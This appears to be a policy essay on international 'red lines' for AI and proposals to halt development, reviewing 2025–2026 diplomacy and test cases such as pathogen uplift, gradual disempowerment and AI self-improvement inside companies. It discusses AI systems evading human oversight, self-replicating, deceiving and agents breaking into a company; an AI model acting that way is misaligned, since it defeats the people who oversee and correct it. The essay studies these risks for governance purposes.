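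The EU added this ban on nudification through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Banning such an obviously abusive use costs most companies nothing, but the postponed safety duties require many ordinary businesses to provide documentation, risk management and human oversight.

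The website describes the practices in the Act's "unacceptable risk" tier as strictly banned within the EU. This is mostly accurate, but some bans have exceptions. Police may use live face recognition to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, usually with prior authorisation, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Act contains the most detailed set of AI prohibitions in force, but some of them are not quite red lines, because red lines allow no exceptions.

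The organisers' claim about nuclear weapons is also a little too broad. They say the United States and China have already agreed on the principle of not delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That covers launch authority, but not necessarily the other command decisions. The statement also provides no means of verification and does not legally bind either president's successors. Even so, it may be the most valuable commitment in the table, because both leading AI powers made it.

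The website also lists the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The treaty binds signatories only if they ratify it, and it does not name any forbidden uses. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and may conclude that it does not.

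Governments came closest to agreeing on a red line for AI behaviour in May 2024, at the Seoul summit where companies pledged to set their own thresholds. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the EU recognised that AI systems able to evade human oversight, for instance by replicating autonomously, could pose severe risks. They planned to work out thresholds for such risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

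### The campaign's timetable

The Call's organisers hoped that, before the deadline, a group of willing countries would promote red lines in forums such as the G7, and the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on which lines are clear and verifiable. They also hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and define a fuller set at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July. None of this happened as planned, although the phrase "red lines" became more common in diplomacy.

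In September 2025, a few days after the Call's launch, Yoshua Bengio presented it to the UN Security Council. By Segerie's count, almost all members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines. China's representative wanted AI to remain under human control and opposed lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. France's representative said that no autonomous weapon should ever make life-or-death decisions without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a binding ban on such weapons "by next year".

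Segerie helped lead the campaign, and his count is somewhat generous. The Chinese and French remarks he quotes support one specific prohibition, on autonomous weapons, and governments disagree about what it would cover. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be impossible to terminate once started, so a drone that chose its own targets would remain legal if it had an off switch.

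Guterres also wanted to ensure that AI "never lowers the barriers" to acquiring prohibited weapons. Taken literally, this is stricter than the campaign's line on weapons of mass destruction. Chatbots already lower a barrier slightly when they help novices plan a laboratory procedure, as they did in the British trial. Segerie pointed out that his campaign had not advocated Guterres's line, and conceded that some red lines are useless or even harmful.

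The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI but was willing to use AI to help enforce an existing ban. President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

The most specific proposal that week came from the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof. He wanted UN members to sign a binding treaty that humans would always control the use of nuclear weapons, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). The treaty would have turned the statement by Biden and Xi into law for every country that joined. Guterres was still making the same case to the Security Council fourteen months later.

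At the Delhi summit, Guterres called for guardrails that preserve human agency, oversight and accountability, and for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The campaign's website lists a workshop it held during the summit among its achievements since the launch, but mentions no endorsement of red lines by the governments there. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that supports red lines, says in *Drawing the Line* (2026) that it warned after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void".

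In June the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for minors, with coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The campaign had hoped that countries in the G7's Hiroshima process, which has a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, would lead the coalition for red lines. But Tanner and colleagues found no mention of the process in the leaders' texts.

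The scientific panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented the Call in 2025, which made the panel seem a promising ally. But they deliberately made no policy recommendations in its first report, published in July, arguing that these would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. The panel could still help negotiators choose verifiable lines by explaining which AI abilities can be measured reliably, but its first planned briefs are about other subjects, such as the environment and child safety.

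### Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres listed "red lines" second among four priorities in his opening speech, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

Under that heading, he said that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make every high-stakes decision in areas such as justice, healthcare and policing. The second rule is fairly concrete, although people would disagree about which decisions are high-stakes. The first is closer to a principle, since countries differ on what counts as discrimination. Both rules had little to do with the dangers that worried the scientists in Beijing, and he did not mention self-replication or systems that people cannot shut down.

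Guterres was more specific about children and weapons. He said that international law must ban "killer robots", and he called for an AI Child Safety Pledge under which no company would allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. The pledge would also require companies to "prove it is safe" before they give children access to an AI system, with child-specific tests and independent oversight. Guterres justified this duty of affirmative demonstration by comparing AI to medicines and toys, but he did not propose it for systems that only adults can use.

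CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a submission in which civil society representatives asked the co-chairs to include specific prohibitions in their summary. They listed biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Panellists at the Dialogue also spoke of building human rights into AI through obligations, safeguards and red lines, according to eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade.

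None of these prohibitions is among the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs reported, as published in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by ODET, the UN's office for digital technologies. The four areas are AI's promise and wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation. The co-chairs wrote that the protection of human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", which is a very weak duty because it requires only consideration.

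The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help explain this result. Governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. To a country with few computers and hardly any AI researchers, a ban on systems that only American and Chinese companies can build may seem less urgent than access to the technology. It would lose little from such a ban, but it might want something in return for supporting it.

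### Washington and Beijing

The United States has mostly chosen voluntary arrangements with its companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but explicitly does not require licensing or preclearance. In Geneva, a White House adviser emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The administration also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

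The administration has also resisted limits on its own use of AI. A presidential memorandum, also from June, orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how it uses their products. A company that refused to let its model run autonomous weapons could lose government business. The administration could still accept such a limit in a treaty, which would bind other armed forces too, but it clearly does not want a supplier to set one.

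China speaks more favourably of international rules and wants a larger part in writing them. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. China also released an action plan that month, which covers eight areas, including security governance. Nothing in the organisation's stated purpose or the titles of these areas suggests a ban.

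The US and Chinese governments do share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from third parties. According to the *Global Call* website, Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at their summit in 2026. In May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would agree on a protocol to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from getting the most advanced models, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Such a protocol could become a real prohibition on giving certain people access to certain models, but it would not restrict what either government builds or does with its own models.

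GCSP's article argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed AI laws, and the EU and India have issued guidance. But governments can agree that engineered pandemics would be terrible without agreeing to forbid the models that might help cause them. Most of these measures direct companies to assess or manage a risk but don't specify when a company must stop.

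### Autumn 2026

AI safety received far more diplomatic attention after the summer's incidents. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Several initiatives followed within about two months, but none prohibits any use or behaviour of AI.

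| Date | Initiative | Participants | Main content | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Call for control of frontier AI models | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory tests before release, and possibly a new international body | Proposed testing duty |
| 23 September | Security Council meeting | Council members, Bengio and three chief executives | Briefings on loss of control | Discussion only |
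| End of September | White House accord | Six American companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary promise of checks |
| 9 November | Paris Call | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders, by President Macron's count | Common evaluation methods and incident reporting | Principles, with some voluntary testing |
| 23 November | UN appeal from Bridgetown | Guterres, at a summit in Barbados | A risk management framework within a year | Principle |

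The first of these comes closest to what the Call's organisers wanted. It came out exactly a year after they launched the Call, and its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describes its three demands. Companies should have to test their models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

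"Convene" means that if a model crossed one of these thresholds, governments would hold a meeting, and the developer could presumably carry on in the meantime. Under a red line, the developer would already be in breach, and under a conditional halt it would have to stop until it met the condition. A meeting could still lead to a red line or a halt, and governments might accept a duty to meet much sooner than a duty to stop. But they would have to agree on a response when a dangerous model already existed, and the developer's home government would probably be part of the negotiations.

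A government can require companies to test their models without specifying which results would keep a model off the market. The EU, for example, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it has no list of abilities that a model may never have.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. The United States and China have the most advanced models, and Britain has the best-known government testing institute. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. France was preparing its own declaration.

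The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the council. Altman said labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The same report describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market.

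Bengio was less diplomatic, saying that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He rejected their argument that competition forces them to hurry, and called for licensing of frontier AI. A licence puts the burden on the developer, who needs permission to proceed. Bengio had presented the Call for Red Lines to the council a year earlier. Licensing is closer to a conditional halt, depending on what evidence a licence would require.

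The White House accord came a week later. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes it as relying on companies to "self-police". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Besides hiring the auditors, the companies are to set up internal safety teams by the end of December. By the end of January, they are to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent boards to review whether they are keeping the accord.

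The companies have yet to define fully which "key areas" the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Until they do, an auditor can check that a company has a control system, but not whether the system monitors the right areas. If the companies chose self-replication or help with weapons as key areas, the accord could at least produce evidence needed for a future red line.

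France's declaration, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. Its signatories agreed on the need for predictable regulation, rigorous evaluation standards, and quick progress on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. But they promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no common limits on risk, as Stanciuc noted in her report on the signing. The United States and China were absent again, as were Google and Meta.

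Two weeks later, Macron proposed making the Paris Call more than voluntary by requiring agreement to its principles as a condition for access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The EU could probably enforce such a condition, because few AI companies would willingly give up its market. A group of middle powers could do the same for red lines by refusing to admit models whose developers had not accepted a prohibition, even if the United States and China never signed. But this would not stop a company from using a dangerous model in its own laboratory, or a government from using one in its armed forces.

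Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a similar condition for small countries. Mottley, who hosted the Bridgetown summit where Macron's video message was shown, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. This resembles the campaign's termination principle, but would work only within one country. If a model were attacking banks elsewhere, Barbados could cut off its own access, but the model would keep running.

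At the same summit, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The proposed framework contains no list of prohibitions. Guterres insisted that he did not want to stop innovation, but he also said that AI models cannot evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety, which is the reasoning behind a conditional halt.

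The next day he spoke to the Security Council about specific prohibitions. He said that only humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons as long as they exist, and he repeated his call to urgently start negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In September 2025 he had wanted a finished treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The red line on these weapons has perhaps the broadest support among governments, but after more than a decade of diplomatic discussions he was still asking for negotiations to start.

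### Where the deadline stands

As of 6 December 2026, governments had not agreed on international red lines for AI, and they will almost certainly miss the Call's deadline. There was also no sign of the organisers' more modest goal, a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement that could lead to treaty negotiations. The closest step was a September statement in which 21 countries and the Commission asked UN members only to consider a new body.

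Some of the people and forums the campaign had counted on will also change soon. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year appeal. France's G7 presidency ends the same day. The next Global Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for any sessions after that.

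Governments will have more chances to agree on red lines in 2027. Britain will chair the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU, and Burnham has already stated his aims for it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials in Brussels are also considering a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections are over. If these talks produce a binding text, the declarations of autumn 2026 suggest that it will begin with testing and incident reports. Prohibitions on nuclear launch decisions or child abuse material could follow fairly easily, because many governments already support them. A ban on self-replicating systems would have almost no existing support to build on.

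## Would red lines act in time to prevent a catastrophe?

Even a red line accepted by every government would prevent a catastrophe only if it made someone stop in time to avoid the damage. How early that happens depends on which dangers the negotiators name and whether they forbid an act or the abilities that make it possible.

### Dangers that a list can miss

Negotiators can only forbid behavior they have thought of. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not clearly cross the campaign's red lines on cyberattacks or self-replication.

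A ban can target the right danger but apply too late. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer who posts online as Katalina makes this objection to proposals to ban any AI that could cause human extinction. Katalina argues that a rule defined by its outcome takes effect only after the outcome, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Nuclear treaties restrict what comes earlier, such as test explosions and stocks of plutonium. Katalina wants AI law to do the same with abilities such as autonomous replication, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception.

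This argument supports prohibiting behaviours, and it applies to badly drafted halts as much as to red lines. But Katalina also expects an AI ban to follow the EU's AI Act, which lets a company build a forbidden system internally and fines it only after it puts the system on the market or into use. Companies could then treat fines as a business cost, or find lawful ways to do almost what the ban forbids, as multinationals do with tax.

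The most serious omission from the campaign's ten examples is superintelligence. A reader who raised this with the organisers imagined systems that surpass people as far as people surpass animals, and doubted that bans on weapons or self-replication would control them. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in five equally likely ways and red lines block four of them. The lines remove 80% of the risk of an accidental catastrophe, but they may remove hardly any of the risk from a system that is looking for a way to cause harm, because it can use the fifth.

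Segerie replied that governments need to stop the precursors to superintelligence, which is why the list includes self-improvement. This is sensible in principle, because a ban would be very hard to enforce against a superintelligence that already existed. But it assumes that superintelligence will come from AI improving itself, and human researchers with bigger computers might also build it. It also assumes that the red line would restrict what companies do, but as worded, it exempts any self-improvement that people explicitly authorise.

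A follow-up comment raised the second problem. Companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models, and a person who approves every AI decision without examining it might barely slow the process. The commenter suggested limiting how well AI agents can do long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. This limit would apply no matter how a company reached that level, but regulators would first need a reliable test.

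The organisers left superintelligence out of the letter for diplomatic reasons. Segerie considers the concept blurry, and he thought that including any specific red line would probably have made the project fail. The 2022 post *Where are the red lines for AI?* used the phrase "red lines" in a stronger sense, to mean a collective decision not to develop AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know how to control it.

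### What a list can do sooner

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines on its website as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". It argues that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. A modest agreement next year could well prevent more harm than a better one in ten years.

Supporters of a halt doubt that rivalry is such an obstacle. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, argues that any country that understood the threat would want a ban for its own survival and would help enforce it. This is probably true of a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, but few governments are, and the United States still prefers voluntary arrangements. The Australian Institute of International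 Affairs, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, calls it a "fragile assumption" that the world still has the political capacity to stop.

Red lines on AI behaviour face a similar difficulty, because governments have accepted almost none of them. So far, the first lines they have agreed on are the ones that would do least to prevent extinction.

The second advantage of red lines is that they don't restrict useful AI. How much benefit people would lose under a halt depends on its scope. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to safe current AI, and the Statement on Superintelligence would restrict only superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed both the Statement and the Call, says in Hardin's press release that people don't need superintelligence to get the most from AI. If he is wrong, a long halt could delay important medical advances.

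A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year and a halt delays it by five years, at a cost of 5 million lives. If the halt guards against a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, it saves more lives than it costs once it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than

5 million / 8 billion = 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600.

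If the catastrophe is a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, a halt is justified only if it lowers the probability by more than 25 percentage points. People who take extinction seriously will therefore accept a halt on fairly weak evidence, while people who worry mainly about smaller disasters will prefer a narrow ban.

*AI pause will likely backfire* disputes the calculation's assumption that a halt makes AI safer. It argues that earlier safety research, which relied on theory, taught people very little about aligning powerful AI and may have misled them. It predicts that a pause would damage research again. This objection seems weaker now, because researchers could spend a halt studying far more capable models than anyone had then.

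*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that delay has drawbacks but makes a strong case for "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to stop even though no one yet knows whether stopping will be necessary. Someone who rejects all serious restraint while admitting that survival might require it is in effect planning to die if it does.

Segerie's main argument for red lines is that progress may be gradual. He doesn't expect a big warning shot, so people might pass the point of no return without noticing. A line agreed in advance would force a decision before then.

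What OpenAI called a warning shot came in the summer of 2026, and governments responded mostly with declarations. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants them to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. He and Segerie agree that governments should decide before an emergency, but they emphasize different decisions.

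Deciding early also increases the risk of a false alarm. Segerie thinks OpenAI's early caution about GPT-2 was reasonable given what people knew, even though a ban on GPT-3-level models would probably have been a mistake. Such a ban would have delayed useful products and might have made people less willing to believe the next warning.

A halt is more likely than red lines to stop systems that would not have caused a catastrophe, because it covers a whole class of systems. The 2023 pause letter would have stopped the training of every model more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since released many such models without a global catastrophe. That outcome does not show that anyone could have been sure beforehand that those models would not cause one.

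### Three test cases

The two approaches would require someone to stop at quite different times, depending on the danger.

| Case | When red lines would first require a stop | When a halt would first require a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A released model helps someone build a pathogen | Before release if the developer must demonstrate safety, otherwise after proof of a breach | Before training, if the model is above the halt's threshold |
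| People gradually hand decisions over to AI | When someone hands over a decision on the list | Possibly never |
| AI rapidly improves itself inside one company | Possibly never, if the company's own staff can authorise it | When the work reaches a limit that also applies inside the company |

**A pathogen.** *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Those using language models often matched or outperformed experts, and the models' safeguards did little to stop them. It remained unclear how far this carries over to physical laboratory work.

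Under the breach reading of a red line, a regulator would need that kind of laboratory evidence, which takes a long time to collect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented a way of making viruses from genetic material. Some novices could use language models, and the others had only the internet. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It tested models from mid-2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. A regulator who waited for such a trial would usually be judging models that newer ones had already surpassed.

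Developers can run smaller trials before release, but the results depend on what they compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either an early version of the new Beam model or Kimi K3, which was already available. The sample was small and included a major outlier, and the results were not statistically significant. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial this small is weak evidence for that.

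Comparing a new model with one already on the market can also hide gradual gains, which a fixed baseline like Anthropic's would reveal. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, the chance would end up about 2.6 times the original (1.1<sup>10</sup>), though no single comparison would look alarming.

The Statement on Superintelligence would not help, because a model can assist with a pathogen without surpassing people at everything else. A limit on training would stop some dangerous new models but not models people have already downloaded. A red line that requires a demonstration of safety before release would probably work better, provided regulators have a reliable test.

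*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any single transformative advance or openly hostile AI. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. As AI takes over that work, the influence people get from this dependence could weaken, and so could their formal means of control.

Suppose that each year organisations hand AI 5% of the decisions that people still make. After 14 years, people would make 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or 49%, of the decisions they make now, although no single year would bring a dramatic change. The campaign's line on nuclear command would reserve one decision for people, and the rule on high-stakes decisions that Guterres proposed in Geneva would reserve many more. Neither would cover a company that lets AI choose its investments.

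A halt might not apply either, since the handover doesn't require superintelligence and organisations could give more decisions to the models they already have. A halt would probably still slow the handover, because people have less reason to rely on a weaker system.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says such scenarios treat society more realistically, but notes that in one of them people never challenge the AI systems that take over their decisions. In practice, people strike, sue and vote against changes they dislike, which makes a smooth handover to AI less likely. But they resist late if they don't notice what they are losing. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends moderating the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's own. This would take many ordinary laws, and a list of absolute bans could supply only a few.

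A red line that applies at release would miss the danger of AI self-improvement inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps to release less to the public to stay ahead of competitors. It found that this internal use appeared to be ungoverned.

Companies openly plan to automate their research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Sam Altman's goals for OpenAI to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". It also quotes Dario Amodei saying that Claude plays a very active role in designing its successor.

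A small difference between thresholds could matter a great deal here. Suppose a company's research starts at its normal speed and then doubles in speed every six months. After T months, it has made

(6 / ln 2) × (2<sup>T/6</sup> − 1)

months' worth of progress at the old speed. The table applies this to twice the normal speed, as in Anthropic's threshold, and to five times, as in OpenAI's, with "several months" taken as three.

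| Threshold | Months until the company reaches it | Months' worth of normal progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the normal speed | 6 | 9 |
| Five times the normal speed | 14 | 35 |
| Five times, sustained for three months | 17 | 53 |

If a regulator then took three months to decide, the company would make another 25 months' worth of progress in the meantime. Real research might accelerate much more slowly or run into bottlenecks, but a regulator could not count on that.

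A halt on large training runs would act sooner than red lines if the improvement needed such runs, but it could miss progress that came from better algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, therefore argues that governments should also stop some research, as they would under MIRI's draft. If a later discovery let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, any halt would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner.

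In September 2026, the Call's organisers and AI Safety Connect made a joint appeal that fixes much of the weakness in the original red line. It asks governments to turn the companies' own limits on self-improvement into a common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority would also require developers to demonstrate that their most capable systems, even those they use only internally, meet safety requirements. A company's engineers could no longer satisfy the rule just by approving the work.

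### Rivals or complements?

Many supporters evidently see no conflict between red lines and a halt. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Daron Acemoglu and Mary Robinson signed both the Call and the Statement on Superintelligence. Max Tegmark signed the Call and is president of FLI, which published the Statement and the 2023 pause letter. PauseAI also signed the Call, and its plan includes something like behaviour prohibitions. It would allow companies to deploy only models without dangerous capabilities, and would update the list of those capabilities as AI advances. PauseAI also says that testing models is not enough on its own.

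*Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* argues that national laws can deal with fraud and discrimination, while treaties are better for dangers that come from countries racing each other. Research supplies the definitions and measurements that both need. The post criticises the AI researcher David Krueger for writing that stopping AI is easier than regulating it.

In the discussion below the post, Krueger argues that stopping and regulating AI are compatible, but that a stop probably has to come before any regulation strong enough to slow AI significantly, because until then any one country that adopted such regulation would lose too much to competitors. Another commenter disagrees mainly about which step makes the other possible, and would start with mandatory safety cases in places such as California and leave international coordination for later.

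If governments start small, they may stop there. Politicians could point to a list of red lines as proof that they had dealt with AI, and campaigners who spend years on a weak agreement have less time to work for a strong one. *We're not ready* describes a similar danger for campaigns that demand a pause too early. They might get a pause that covers only some countries or only large training runs. Companies could then resume development through methods the rules had missed, or by adopting safeguards that look good but are inadequate.

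Evidence on whether small commitments lead to larger ones is mixed. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues examined whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a bigger one, and some results showed the opposite. Governments may behave differently from individuals, and there are treaties that show both outcomes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their production of the main ozone-depleting gases, but three years later they agreed to end production. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, and countries did not conclude a treaty banning those until 1996, and that treaty has still not taken effect.

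Campaigners have not been satisfied with weak agreements. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc, but CeSIA still complained that the call lacked enforcement. Similarly, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that leaders made at the UN in September but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

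Whether a weak agreement helps or hinders a stronger one probably depends on what means of enforcement it creates. A treaty on AI self-improvement that gave inspectors access to companies and records of their training runs would make a later halt easier to enforce. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be worth having for its own sake, but it wouldn't help anyone stop a training run.
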